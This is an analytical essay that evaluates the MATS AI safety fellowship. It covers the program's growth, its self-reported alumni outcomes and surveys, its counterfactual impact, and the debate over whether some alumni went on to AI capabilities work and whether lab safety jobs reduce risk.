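# MATS: what happened to its alumni, what the program has published about itself, and what its critics say

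## What MATS is, how it has grown and how it reports on itself

MATS is a research fellowship for people who want to work on AI safety, the field that tries to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. It pairs each participant with an experienced researcher as a mentor and pays for several months of full-time research, mostly in Berkeley, California, and in London. The nonprofit MATS Research runs the program. It began in late 2021 at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) as "SERI MATS", with MATS standing for ML (machine learning) Alignment Theory Scholars, and later became the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program. MATS now calls its participants fellows, but called them scholars in its reports until about 2025. It counted 631 alumni in a call for applications that closed in September 2026.

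MATS justifies its program by describing AI risk as one of the world's most "talent-constrained" problems. It looks for researchers that ordinary hiring might miss, including some with no background in machine learning. The case for MATS therefore depends on whether its money and its mentors' time produce safety researchers the field would otherwise have lacked.

### What a fellow receives

The most recent cohort, Autumn 2026, ran for ten weeks from 28 September to 4 December. Each fellow received $13,000 a month, made up of a $5,000 stipend and $8,000 for computing to run experiments on AI models. MATS also covered housing, meals and travel, and provided an office in Berkeley or London.

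Applicants choose among seven tracks, ranging from empirical research and theory to policy, biosecurity and founding new organisations. Each track contains several "streams", each led by one or more mentors with their own research agenda. Many mentors work at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Others come from nonprofits such as Redwood Research. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page, a fellow can expect at least an hour a week with the mentor. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, a MATS employee who helps them plan the project and deal with obstacles. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan halfway through and present their results at a closing symposium.

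Fellows' experiences vary a good deal. In the Anthropic stream, mentors pitch projects in the first week, fellows try some out and state their preferences, and from the second week each fellow works under the mentor who proposed their project. One biosecurity mentor leaves the choice of project largely to the fellow, offers two half-hour meetings a week and says in advance that the mentoring does not include debugging code.

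Fellows may then apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, with funding and continued mentorship, and MATS accepts roughly 80% of those who apply. The extension has become much more common. The *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* reports that 33 of that summer's 60 fellows applied for what was then a four-month extension and 25 got one. After Summer 2025, 75 of 98 fellows continued, according to MATS's next call for applications. For the majority of recent fellows, the ten or twelve weeks are therefore the start of a stay that lasts most of a year, and any outcome seen a year later also reflects the extension.

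Funding changes from cohort to cohort. According to MATS, Summer 2026 lasted twelve weeks and came with a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. For Winter 2027, MATS is offering a stipend of $6,400 a month, rising to $7,680 during the extension, and up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical tracks. After Summer 2023, the program cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour and used the savings to fund about 18 more fellows. The Winter 2027 stipend is again equivalent to $40 an hour.

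### Growth since 2021

The first cohort was a trial. Alignment researcher Evan Hubinger did all the mentoring, according to SERI's *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, recommended three early grants for the program, totaling $195,000.

Nearly all public counts of fellows and mentors since then come from MATS, and their quality varies. The counts for Summer 2022 and Summer 2025 come from cohort pages that MATS wrote afterwards, MATS's *Summer 2022* and MATS's *Summer 2025*. Those for Winter 2022-23 and Summer 2024 appear in profiles of individual alumni, MATS's *Quentin Feuillade-Montixi* and MATS's *Paul "Lorxus" Rapoport*. The Winter 2024-25 figures are the least certain. MATS expected to take 80 fellows, MATS (2025) later put its last two programs at "~80-90", and the mentor figure is one reader's count of the names on MATS's website. MATS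 announced the Summer 2026 figures in advance on its *Summer 2026* page. An unsigned analysis of admissions data from May 2026, apparently an internal document of MATS (2026), counts about 120 offers, which supports those figures.

| Cohort | Number | Fellows | Mentors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2021-22 (trial) | 1.0 | not stated | 1 |
| Summer 2022 | 2.0 | 31 | 7 |
| Winter 2022-23 | 3.0 | 58 | 17 |
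| Summer 2023 | 4.0 | 60 | 15 |
| Winter 2023-24 | 5.0 | 63 | 20 |
| Summer 2024 | 6.0 | about 90 | 40 |
| Winter 2024-25 | 7.0 | about 80 to 90 | about 55 |
| Summer 2025 | 8.0 | 98 | 57 |
| Winter 2026 | 9.0 | not stated | not stated |
| Summer 2026 | 10.0 | 120 (announced) | 100 (announced) |
| Autumn 2026 | 11.0 | not stated | not stated |

Adding up the rows overstates the number of people, probably because some attended twice. The cohorts from Summer 2022 to Summer 2025 total about 480 fellows, but in a call that closed in January 2026, MATS counted only 446 over its first four years. MATS has also given two different mentor counts for Winter 2023-24, 20 and 23.

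Between Summer 2023 and Summer 2026 the cohort doubled while the number of mentors rose from 15 to 100, so the ratio fell from four fellows per mentor to 1.2. In the large shared streams several mentors often supervise one project together, so the attention each fellow gets has not necessarily tripled. But mentors are no longer as hard to find as in 2023, when MATS named mentor time as its main bottleneck, alongside a shortage of funds. For Winter 2024-25, 87 prospective mentors applied and asked for a total of 223 fellows, when MATS had about 80 places. For Summer 2025, 115 applied and 57 took part.

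MATS also added an autumn cohort in 2026 to the two it had been running each year, as part of what it called a shift to three fellowships a year.

### What MATS has published about its results

Four evaluations make up most of the public record. MATS wrote the *Summer 2023 Postmortem* in the last months of 2023, while that cohort's extension was still running, and based it on surveys of fellows and mentors. A similar retrospective on Winter 2023-24 followed in 2024. In October 2024 MATS published an analysis of alumni careers, based on a survey earlier that year of people from its first four programs; 72 replied, or 46% of those alumni. The fourth evaluation covers only the April to July 2024 extension, which had 36 participants. MATS followed up with them about five months after it ended, so the evaluation cannot have come out before the end of 2024.

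No full cohort retrospective or alumni report appears to have followed. In September 2025, *MATS 8.0 Research Projects* (Michala, Filan and Kidd, 2025) listed the Summer 2025 fellows' projects without assessing them. MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. A summary of the answers is among 31 unsigned analyses from May 2026, written to help design the next round of admissions. MATS warns in the summary that alumni chose whether to respond and that successful alumni were more likely to do so.

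Instead of publishing reports, MATS has updated a set of headline figures in its calls for applications. In autumn 2025 it advertised more than 115 papers with over 5,200 citations. A year later it advertised more than 215 publications with over 17,000 citations, along with the share of alumni who work in AI safety. These figures are recent, unlike the evaluations, but MATS does not explain in the calls how many alumni it failed to trace or how it decided which jobs and papers to count.

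At most about a third of the 631 alumni came from the cohorts up to Winter 2023-24. No full retrospective covers any later cohort, and by then the program had larger intakes, several times as many mentors and a longer extension. Using the older reports as evidence about MATS today therefore means extrapolating from a smaller program.

### Counterfactual impact

Even a complete record of alumni careers would not show how much MATS contributed to them. The program's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it.

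The number of alumni working in AI safety doesn't measure the program's counterfactual impact, which is only the part of their careers that the program changed. Suppose a strong applicant with a doctorate in machine learning would have found a job on a safety team within a few months without the fellowship. If she takes it, writes a paper and then joins that same team, she adds one to the count, though the program's impact may be only that she arrives better trained, and perhaps a year later. A fellow who would otherwise have spent his career at an ordinary software company also adds one, but nearly all of his later safety work results from the program.

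The stronger the applicants a selective program admits, the better its alumni statistics will look, and the more likely it is that those people would have done well without it.

Some fellows would have worked on AI safety without MATS, and others would not. When MATS asked the Summer 2023 cohort how they would otherwise have spent the summer, one said they would have done an internship with the same mentor, but remotely and in a worse environment. Another would have been writing a thesis in pure mathematics. The *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* reports that half of the cohort named independent research as a likely alternative and 41% named a job at a tech company, with more than one answer allowed. These answers are useful, but they are guesses about one summer, and people who spent it on other work could still have returned to safety later.

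The program's effect also depends on what other people would have done without it. If a MATS alumnus fills a safety team's only opening, the runner-up goes elsewhere, and the team gains only the difference between the two candidates. Mentors also give up hours they could have spent on their own research.

The program's average impact may differ from its marginal impact, which is the impact of the last fellow admitted. Marius Hobbhahn, who attended in Winter 2022-23, went on to found Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. In a testimonial that MATS printed in a recruiting post, he said that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS." He is the person best placed to make that claim, although a recruiting post is likely to feature the most favourable cases. A few founders like him could give the program a high average impact even if the 120th fellow in a cohort added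 very little. The impact of the 120th fellow is more useful than the average for deciding whether to admit 150.

MATS has adopted this standard for itself and acknowledged that it does not yet have the data to apply it. In *Impact Analyst* (2026), a job notice last updated on 7 September, MATS defines the standard as "counterfactual, marginal impact — not raw outcome counts." It writes that it directs tens of millions of dollars a year towards AI safety research and that its understanding of its own impact is "more qualitative than it should be." The analyst will decide which outcomes to collect and how often, consolidate the historical records, and have informed evaluators check random samples of the data. MATS then wants to know what the marginal fellow and the marginal mentor are worth, which past research bets were strong or weak, and how fast the program should grow.

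MATS advertises raw outcome counts to applicants. A job notice has some reason to make the task look large, but this admission fits the publication record, and an organisation that depends on donors gains little by exaggerating how poorly it can measure its results. MATS advertised for an analyst to work out how fast it should expand after it had already moved to three cohorts a year. It wanted the analyst to start by 1 December 2026, which fell in the final week of that year's third cohort.

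## What fellows, mentors and alumni report in surveys

Most public evidence on how MATS changes careers comes from participants' own reports. The detailed surveys cover only cohorts up to Winter 2023-24, when the program was much smaller.

### The 2024 alumni survey

In 2024, 72 alumni of the first four MATS programs, 46% of the total, answered a survey by MATS. Of these, 49% said they were working or interning on AI alignment or control, which means research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend and on limiting the damage if they don't. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS adds the two figures to get its headline result, that 78% of respondents were doing alignment work. One respondent reported a capabilities role.

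Independent research is less stable than a job. One alumnus had spent years applying for AI safety positions and now found living on short-term grants too stressful to continue.

More than half of the alumni did not answer. The survey therefore documents alignment work by only 78% of the 46% who responded, which is about 36% of all alumni of the four programs, or some 56 people out of about 157. The true share could range from 36%, if none of the nonrespondents did such work, to 90%, if all of them did, though neither extreme is plausible. If nonrespondents were half as likely as respondents to be doing alignment work, the share would be about 57%. Someone who has left the field has less reason to fill in a survey from a safety program, so the true figure was probably below 78%, but the survey doesn't show how far below. When a reader asked for more detail on employers, MATS replied that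 the survey's employment data were incomplete and that it was tracing alumni separately.

The hiring figures are also based on few people. About 39 respondents (54%) had applied for a job since the fellowship and got past the first round. Among those who gave details, 64% accepted an offer. MATS does not state how many gave details, but even if all 39 did, only about 25 people accepted an offer, roughly a third of respondents.

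About 49 respondents (68%) had published alignment research during or since the program. MATS used a broad definition of publishing that included posts on LessWrong, a discussion forum with no peer review. These posts were the most common type of publication, at 45%, but alumni also listed conference and journal papers.

### What alumni credit to MATS

According to MATS, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. This figure is separate from the 78% for current work. Only 68% of the 72 respondents had published anything, so it can't be a share of all of them. It is presumably a share of the roughly 49 who had published, or about 38 people.

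The figure is weak evidence that MATS caused the publications, mainly because "possibly" covers a wide range of probabilities. An alumnus who saw an 80% chance of writing the paper anyway could honestly choose it. Suppose 30 of the 38 chose "possibly" and meant a 20% chance that the work would not have existed, while the other 8 chose "probably" and meant 75%. The program would then account for about 12 of the 49 authors' publications, or a quarter. If 30 had chosen "probably" and 8 "possibly", it would account for about half. Both shares are far below 78%, and readers cannot tell which case is closer to the truth because MATS has not published the split.

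The answer is also nearly always true in one sense, because a fellow who joins a mentor's project will write a paper that would not otherwise have existed in that form. But the fellow might have written a different paper instead, and what matters for the field is how much better the MATS paper is. Alumni made smaller claims about this, with 8% saying that MATS had made their publication "much higher" in quality. Another 10% said the program had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

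About a fifth of respondents described some further result, such as starting an organisation. The founder of Timaeus, a research group, thought that something like its research agenda would probably have appeared without MATS, but more than a year later. The founder of Cadenza Labs, another research group, thought it probably wouldn't have existed in any form. A founder of PRISM Eval said that MATS had sped up the organisation by more than six months, had made it much better and had possibly been necessary for it to exist. This last answer makes sense as an expression of uncertainty, but it's hard to turn into a measurement, because the program cannot have sped up an organisation that would otherwise never have existed.

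Alumni can judge more reliably how the program helped them, because they experienced it directly. 49% said MATS had helped their job applications by improving their research or technical skills, and 38% said it had helped by giving them credentials that employers recognise. Only 8% said it had contributed nothing. More alumni put a high value on their peers (82%) than on their mentors (72%), and 63% had met a research collaborator. Some of what alumni valued therefore came from the people MATS admitted rather than from what it taught. The mentors who helped least were generally short of time or new to mentoring.

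A later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, gives a similar ranking and includes more recent fellows. In the unsigned summary, MATS concludes that connections and credentials mattered more than skills, but its table shows that respondents named greater skill most often (32), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). The conclusion holds only if one adds the last three together. The distinction matters for the program's impact because a better-trained researcher is more useful in any job, while a line on a résumé may only affect which of two good candidates gets the job, though it can also save the employer time.

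In the 2024 survey, MATS also asked whether the program had harmed any of these outcomes. Many alumni said no. One thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their machine learning job, and another complained that writing a research proposal and preparing a short talk took a good deal of time away from research. A third called the experience slightly negative overall because it had made them feel they had no place in the AI safety community and had slowed their involvement. Another was heading into technical research because of MATS but was less than 70% sure that this was a good thing. MATS does not give the number of complaints, and anyone the program had put off the field entirely was unlikely to fill in the survey.

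### Ratings of the Winter 2023-24 fellows

For Winter 2023-24, MATS surveyed people during the program and as it ended, which avoided most of the non-response problem. Of the 63 fellows, 56 filled in the final survey, and mentors evaluated 56. But nobody had a career outcome to report yet. In a comment on the *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, MATS had already acknowledged that it could not judge a fellow's impact until about 3 to 12 months after the program. It also found it plausible that the top one to five fellows in a cohort produce most of the impact, which would make an average over all fellows a poor guide.

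Halfway through the winter program, MATS asked mentors how strongly they believed each fellow should receive further support to continue AI safety research. The average was 8.1 out of 10, where 5 meant a moderate preference and 10 a very strong belief. Mentors also rated the fellows, on average, 7.4 for technical depth, 6.9 for knowledge of the field and 7.2 for research taste, meaning judgement about which problems to pursue and when to drop them.

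The mentors who gave these favourable scores knew the work closely, but they had picked these fellows from 429 applicants and were partly grading their own choices. The separate scores may also contain less information than they appear to, since MATS found that a single impression of overall quality explained 60 to 70% of the variation in mentor evaluations from four later cohorts.

Mentors also predicted that 43 of the 56 fellows could publish a first-author paper at a top conference within a year if they wanted to, 23 could get an offer from an AI lab's safety team, and 9 could found a research organisation.

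Ten MATS alumni graded the fellows' written research plans, giving up to 20 points for describing the risk, 40 for explaining how the research would reduce it and 40 for the planned work. The median score was 76 out of 100, and MATS concluded that most fellows can formulate and present a research plan. The fellows had written no such plan before the program, so the score doesn't measure how much they learned. An audience that included other fellows and MATS staff gave the fellows' closing talks an average of 86 out of 100.

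The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, funded 30 of the 42 fellows who applied to it for the extension. This was a harder test because the fund had to spend its own money, but it was not fully independent of the program's help. MATS had designed the research plan around the fund's application form, and one of the fund's grantmakers had run a workshop for the fellows.

MATS asked fellows at the start and again at the end what stood between them and a career in AI safety. The obstacles that shrank most were lack of mentorship, lack of collaborators, inexperience with a particular research agenda and difficulty writing grant proposals. At the start, 69% felt unconfident about submitting a proposal; by the end, 82% felt confident. The program works directly on these four obstacles, which makes it easier to believe that it caused the change, although ten weeks of full-time research anywhere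 would have helped with some of them. Funding became a more common obstacle. The most common obstacle at the end was publication record, which over 60% of fellows still named.

Mentors were pleased with the program, rating their likelihood of recommending it at 8.2 out of 10, compared with 9.2 among fellows. Far fewer mentors said that MATS had advanced their own research agenda than had expected it to. Almost all (95%) said that taking one more fellow would slow progress on their own projects. When MATS asked mentors what was the biggest difference their mentoring had made, one said that two promising people had got a chance to try research. This mentor added that without their mentoring, the people who missed out might have been two others, because at least one of the mentees had another offer.

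### After the spring 2024 extension

MATS reports more mixed results for the 36 winter fellows who stayed for the extension. Sixteen fellows, mostly based in London, answered a survey as the extension ended, and 18 answered questions roughly five months later. MATS warns that the sample is small and that those who replied may not represent the rest.

Around 75% of the extension's fellows published their research as a paper, blog post or codebase. MATS gives a figure of 57% for peer-reviewed work, but describes it once as a share of those who published and once as a share of the whole group. If the first description is correct, about 43% of the whole group had a paper accepted. Fellows were evenly divided over whether their output had fallen below, met or exceeded their expectations.

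Of the 18 who answered the later questions, 11 (61%) were working full-time on AI safety and 4 (22%) were doing some work related to it. The other 3 (17%) had no job in December 2024. Half of the 36 fellows did not reply, so the share of all 36 in full-time safety work could have been from 31% to 81%, and the share without a job from 8% to 58%. A third of the respondents were independent researchers and 22% were doing PhDs. MATS gives the share hired by established organisations as 6% in one place and about 17% in another. The second figure fits better because the categories then add up to 18 people.

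Most fellows had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who planned to do so and succeeded. One person joined a frontier lab in a technical role outside safety. A few people succeeded in other plans. One co-founded an organisation, two entered or continued PhD programs, and one got a job at a safety organisation and said this had "probably only happened because of MATS."

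This seems to conflict with the mentors' forecast, made about ten months earlier, that 23 of the winter fellows could get an offer from a lab's safety team, but both results can be right. Fellows hired straight after the winter program did not need an extension, so the strongest candidates may be missing from the follow-up. Some fellows were also hired later. MATS quotes one fellow, Sara Price, calling the extension the most valuable part of the program, and Ryan Kidd of MATS has since said that Price, now at Anthropic, would not have been hired without it. Still, the mentors probably overestimated how easily a capable fellow could get one of very few openings.

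At least 60% of the fellows who answered the first survey worried about their technical readiness, and one concern was that labs wanted three to five years of engineering experience. MATS called the cases of unemployment a partial failure to prepare fellows for leaving the program. It blamed inadequate backup plans, the difficulty of moving from supervised research into industry and, in some cases, insufficient skill.

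### The missing comparison group

Alumni surveys leave out the people MATS turned away, even if every alumnus replies. Laura Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, examined how 17 such programs evaluate themselves and found none that had published a comparison group or followed up its rejected applicants. She counts MATS among the most transparent of the 17, but objects that it pools "possibly" answers with "probably" answers. She also cites a finding that MATS had presented as information about stipends, that 30% of the alumni surveyed in 2024 would have taken part without one. She argues that people that motivated are the most likely to have entered alignment research anyway, so MATS may be measuring how well it selects people and reporting it as the effect of the program.

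Her argument is strong, although the 30% figure supports it less well than she suggests. In an earlier round of the same question, alumni who named low sums explained that they had savings or a job to return to, or that MATS already covered their housing and food. Someone may also offer to work unpaid because no other program would provide the same mentor. The Winter 2023-24 fellows gave more direct evidence at the start of the program. If MATS had not existed, 24% expected to be doing independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% expected to be doing it with one, and 21% expected to be at a technology company doing other work. So a good part of the cohort expected that without MATS they would be doing the same research with less support.

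Kidd replied to Thomas-Walters that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that it does not aim for every hire to be one that would never have happened otherwise. This goal is reasonable, since getting a good researcher to work a year sooner is valuable, but it is a looser standard than the "counterfactual, marginal impact" in MATS's own job notice. The alumni survey also does little to test whether MATS meets it. MATS published figures on how much the program had sped up publications, but none on how much sooner alumni had found jobs.

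Kidd also said that MATS was working on an updated impact analysis and that Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, had done several detailed internal studies of the program, which it never published. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of that funder's staff, cites the funder's larger surveys as evidence that such work has had "large and predictable effects" on people now in the field. More surveys of this kind would reduce the uncertainty about who replies, but an alumnus who says that MATS saved six months is still guessing how long the route without MATS would have taken. MATS has published nothing about how long that route took the applicants it narrowly rejected.

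## Where alumni work, and whether MATS supplies capabilities research

MATS's headline job figure covers more people than its surveys do. In its autumn 2025 call for applications to the Winter 2026 program, MATS wrote that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded an AI safety or security start-up that was still active. MATS repeated both percentages in its call for Autumn 2026, which closed on 7 June 2026.

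The cohorts that finished before 2025 had roughly 300 people in total, so 80% is about 240 and 10% is about 30. Some of those 30 founders share a start-up. Their companies include Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception; Timaeus, which studies how AI systems develop during training; and Atla AI, Leap Labs, Theorem Labs and Workshop Labs. MATS also wrote that more than 200 alumni worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, RAND, Redwood Research and similar places. It did not say how many of them were at frontier labs, which is what its critics most want to know.

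MATS has not explained how it arrived at 80%. The figure most likely comes from a search of public employment information. Kidd wrote in a 2024 reply that alumni's employers were usually public and that MATS was looking them up (*All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*). Such a search would avoid the 2024 survey's non-response problem, but MATS would still need a rule for which jobs count as safety work.

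The two percentages stayed the same from autumn 2025 to June 2026 while MATS updated the paper count beside them, so it may have reused the old job figures. By summer 2026, MATS had dropped the date limit and stated on its homepage that 80% of all alumni worked in the field. It counted 527 researchers by then, over 200 more than the original figure covered, and many of them had only recently finished the program.

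The alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 doesn't clearly show where alumni work, because MATS's summary of it gives conflicting figures. The text puts 50% to more than 80% of respondents at AI safety organisations, depending on the cohort, but the table puts the share at 83% to 100%. The table also puts 50% to 100% of each cohort at a frontier lab.

In its autumn 2025 call, MATS reported 5,200 citations and more than 115 papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review. In June 2026 it reported 12,300 citations and more than 200 papers of any kind. Some of the increase in citations comes from older papers that researchers keep citing. The autumn 2025 call also gave an h-index of 32, meaning that 32 of the papers had at least 32 citations each and the other 80 or so had no more than 32. A 2023 paper featured on the MATS homepage describes a way to split a language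 model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Citations show that other researchers use these papers, but not that the work makes AI safer. Without MATS, mentors would have written some of the papers with other collaborators.

### An outside count

Christopher Clay, who does not work for MATS, assembled profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programs, including 218 from MATS, probably in 2025. He found that the share working in AI safety was close to MATS's own figure. His finding is useful because he had no program to promote, but he worked quickly, extracting the data with AI tools and judging by eye who worked in AI safety. He asked readers to treat the results as a rough guide.

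Clay also estimated that 4.5% of the 647, or about 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the teams explicitly devoted to safety. Not all of these are capabilities roles, meaning jobs that make AI systems more powerful. The estimate would include a recruiter or policy analyst at OpenAI, for example. It would also miss an engineer building more powerful models at a smaller company. Clay gave no separate figure for MATS.

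His data do show that MATS fellows rarely need further training of this kind. Of the 218, 15 (6.9%) went on to another fellowship, compared with 11.1% across all nine programs and 20.2% at ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, England.

### How many alumni work on capabilities

In the 2024 survey, one of 72 respondents (1.4%) reported working on capabilities. MATS first published a figure of 7%, based on a list of five alumni, then corrected it. Two of the five had not completed the program in the period the survey covered. Two of the other three replied in September 2024, too late to be included in MATS's statistics.

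MATS nevertheless published what all three said about their jobs. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, and another described their work as alignment and pretraining at Anthropic. In pretraining, a model acquires most of its general ability by learning from an enormous amount of text, so this is capabilities work at a leading AI company. The third worked at an accelerator for start-ups that aim to improve AI safety, which few people would call capabilities work.

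With the two late replies, the share would be 3 of 74, or 4.1%. Kidd called this figure misrepresentative because it left out several other alumni who had also replied late. He was right that adding only the capabilities workers would inflate the share, but MATS could have added all the late replies and published the result. Kidd also said that some people on lab safety teams had ticked both the alignment and capabilities boxes, so respondents did not all separate the two categories in the same way.

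In spring 2024, before the 2024 survey, Kidd wrote that 3.7% of surveyed alumni were working on capabilities, and that one of them had moved to safety projects as soon as possible. A 2026 comment under *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* gave a ratio of eight alumni in safety roles to every one in capabilities roles, citing "longitudinal MATS career data". The writer is almost certainly Kidd, since he refers to "our alumni" and revises an estimate that Kidd published in 2023. MATS has not released the data. If the 80% figure came from the same data, about 10% of alumni are in capabilities roles, or roughly 30 of the 300 who finished before 2025.

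| Date | Group | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | Surveyed MATS alumni, number not given | 3.7% in capabilities | Alumni's own answers |
| 2024 survey | 72 alumni of the first four programs | 1.4% in capabilities | Alumni's own answers |
| 2024 survey with two late replies | 74 alumni | 4.1% in capabilities | Alumni's own answers |
| Probably 2025 | 647 fellows from nine programs | 4.5% at frontier labs outside safety teams | Clay's reading of profiles |
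| 2026 | MATS alumni, number not given | 8 in safety to 1 in capabilities | Unpublished MATS career data |

These figures, about 1% and 10%, do not show a trend because they measure different things. The surveys probably missed alumni on pretraining teams more often than those still in safety, so the true share may have been well above 1.4% in 2024. The later ratio leaves out everyone who does neither kind of work, and it includes newer cohorts. Early alumni also had two more years to change jobs, so the ratio could have worsened without any change in the people MATS admits.

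Clay's estimate is compatible with the 8 to 1 ratio. If 10% of his 218 MATS fellows were in capabilities roles at frontier labs, they would make up 22 of his 30 people, which is possible because several of the other programs mainly prepare people for policy work. The 8 to 1 ratio is the best figure to use for now, because it is the most recent and appears to come from career records. It is also the least favourable to MATS, so Kidd is unlikely to have picked it to flatter the program.

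### MATS's defence in 2023

In May 2023 MATS published replies by Kidd to people who thought AI safety programs were growing too fast. One complaint was that the programs trained more researchers than the field had jobs for. Kidd answered that alumni were creating jobs, since three had already started a team or organisation that was hiring, and that public interest in AI would bring new employers and funders. He also counted alumni who returned to universities or ordinary companies as successes if they did more safety-relevant work there or gained skills for a later safety job, a standard that almost any career would meet.

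Jobs remained scarce for some fellows, including those from the spring 2024 extension who had hoped to join a frontier lab. Thomas-Walters cites Weronika Żurek's estimate that research programs across the field would produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026 alone. Żurek finds the field short of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers, rather than junior researchers. One commenter in the 2026 discussion expected a shortage of people instead, because donations from Anthropic's staff would soon leave funders with more money than good people to spend it on. Both could be right if the new money pays for experienced people that a ten-week program cannot produce.

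The other complaint was that MATS drew people into AI who would make it more powerful. Kidd replied that the median fellow was already a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and that most would have worked in AI anyway. MATS advertised mainly through AI safety networks, required background reading on the subject, and paid much less than an industry internship. Kidd later defended low pay as a way to select people who care enough about the goal to give up salary.

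These filters did not work as well as MATS expected. In 2023 Kidd thought it "very unlikely" that the program produced even one to five capabilities researchers per cohort. If 10% of alumni are now in capabilities roles, a cohort of 60 has produced about six, though some may have moved into those roles years later for reasons unrelated to MATS.

### The break-even calculation

Kidd's main argument in 2023 was that the program would do good even if some alumni went into capabilities. He estimated that the benefit of one more median fellow in safety would offset the harm of 5 to 10 more median capabilities researchers, because he thought most capabilities researchers do "pointless stuff like image generation" and safety has more easy discoveries left to make. The 2026 comment raises the estimate to about 100 capabilities researchers, but allows that 10 "isn't crazy". Neither estimate comes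 with a calculation.

One can test the conclusion without accepting either number. At 8 to 1, ninety alumni consist of 80 safety researchers and 10 capabilities researchers. If *b* is the average benefit of a safety hire and *h* the average harm of a capabilities hire, then:

net effect = 80*b* − 10*h*

The total is negative only if one capabilities hire does more than eight times as much harm as one safety hire does good (*h* > 8*b*). At Kidd's lowest ratio of 5, the harm done by all ten capabilities hires would cancel the good done by two safety hires. That ratio would have to be more than 40 times too high for the program to do more harm than good.

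If half of the safety jobs achieve nothing, the benefit falls to 40*b* and the threshold falls from 8 to 4. That still leaves a wide margin if the average capabilities hire does little harm.

But Kidd's ratio is for the median capabilities researcher, and a member of Anthropic's pretraining team is far from typical. Someone who helps to train one of the most powerful models could easily matter 40 times as much as someone who works on image generation. A safety researcher at the same lab might also matter far more than a typical one, which would restore some of the margin. The calculation requires a comparison of the safety and capabilities researchers whom labs actually hire, and nobody has published one.

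It also leaves out what fellows would have done without MATS. Kidd says most would have worked in AI anyway, which would make MATS responsible for less of the harm. But many would have worked on safety anyway, so MATS is also responsible for less of the benefit. If MATS was decisive for 20 of the 80 safety careers and 5 of the 10 capabilities careers, the threshold is 4. If it was decisive for the same 20 safety careers and all 10 capabilities careers, the threshold is 2.

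Averages also hide the effect of a few unusual careers. One participant in the 2026 discussion pointed out that efforts to recruit people to work on AI risk had, loosely speaking, contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. On that view, such efforts have probably done more harm than good so far. Another participant, who wrote *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, replied that anyone who counts the labs must also count the whole movement concerned with catastrophic risk. She added that AI now attracts so much money and interest from elsewhere that new recruits will speed it up much less than earlier ones did. This is a good reason to expect less harm from an ordinary hire, but a single influential founder could still outweigh a whole cohort.

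Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, expects some of the harm to come from start-ups. In late 2025 he predicted that young people encouraged to found safety companies would often end up selling the big labs simulated tasks for training their models. Kidd knew of only two such companies from the AI safety community, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. Habryka answered that the business had only just become profitable and that many more would follow within a year or two. MATS's 10% figure for founders doesn't help to settle this, because MATS hasn't published the full list of companies or its test for calling one a safety start-up.

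### Safety jobs at frontier labs

The calculation assumes that the 80 safety researchers reduce risk on average. Many people dispute this for the researchers who work at frontier labs. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

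Habryka argued in late 2025 that progress on safety would be much the same if the labs' applied safety researchers had never worked there. As evidence, he cited Kimi K2, a Chinese model that he considered about as well aligned as Anthropic's models and about as likely to stay safe if scaled up to superintelligence. He thought the most that safety researchers had achieved was to show how difficult alignment is. In his view, jobs at the labs had hindered even that by pressuring a great many people to understate the difficulty and the risk.

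The comparison with Kimi K2 is weaker than it looks, because the developers of a later model can copy safety methods that other labs have published. Two models may therefore behave alike because the research worked and spread. The point about pressure is more serious, because someone whose income, colleagues and shares all depend on a company would find it hard to conclude that the company should not exist, and that person is still a success in a job count.

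Kidd replied that Anthropic's safety work was not worthless and that he wanted more people doing it. He did not think it was good for the world that AI companies were doubling or tripling each year, but he thought it would be bad for safety talent to fall behind. In 2024 he had argued that MATS gives lab safety teams more experienced applicants who care more about the risks, and that a better pool of applicants probably leads the labs to hire more safety staff in total. Neel Nanda, a MATS mentor at Google DeepMind who acknowledged his bias, added that some alignment research requires direct access to the most advanced models. He also thought it was extremely important for whoever builds human-level AI to have an excellent alignment team.

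These arguments are good if the labs will build such systems whatever their safety staff do, but much weaker if safety staff help a lab go faster or stop speaking frankly once they work there. Kidd conceded some of this in 2024, when he said he sympathised with the worry that young researchers' values might drift at a lab, or that they might find it hard to raise the alarm. MATS planned a workshop on safety culture in response.

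As evidence of fellows' motives, Kidd cited mentors' ratings from Winter 2023-24. Mentors gave the median fellow 8 out of 10 for commitment to reducing AI risk and gave 85% of fellows at least 6. A score of 5 described someone who might abandon the work if it became too inconvenient. A critic objected that many of these mentors worked at the labs. Kidd then found that lab mentors had given lower scores, averaging 7.3 against 8.0 from the others. Of the fellows who scored 5 or less, 63% had a mentor at a lab, compared with 27% of the rest. Kidd thought that lab mentors were probably both stricter and supervising less committed fellows. If the second explanation is even partly right, the fellows with the best route into a lab were also the most likely to drift away from safety once there.

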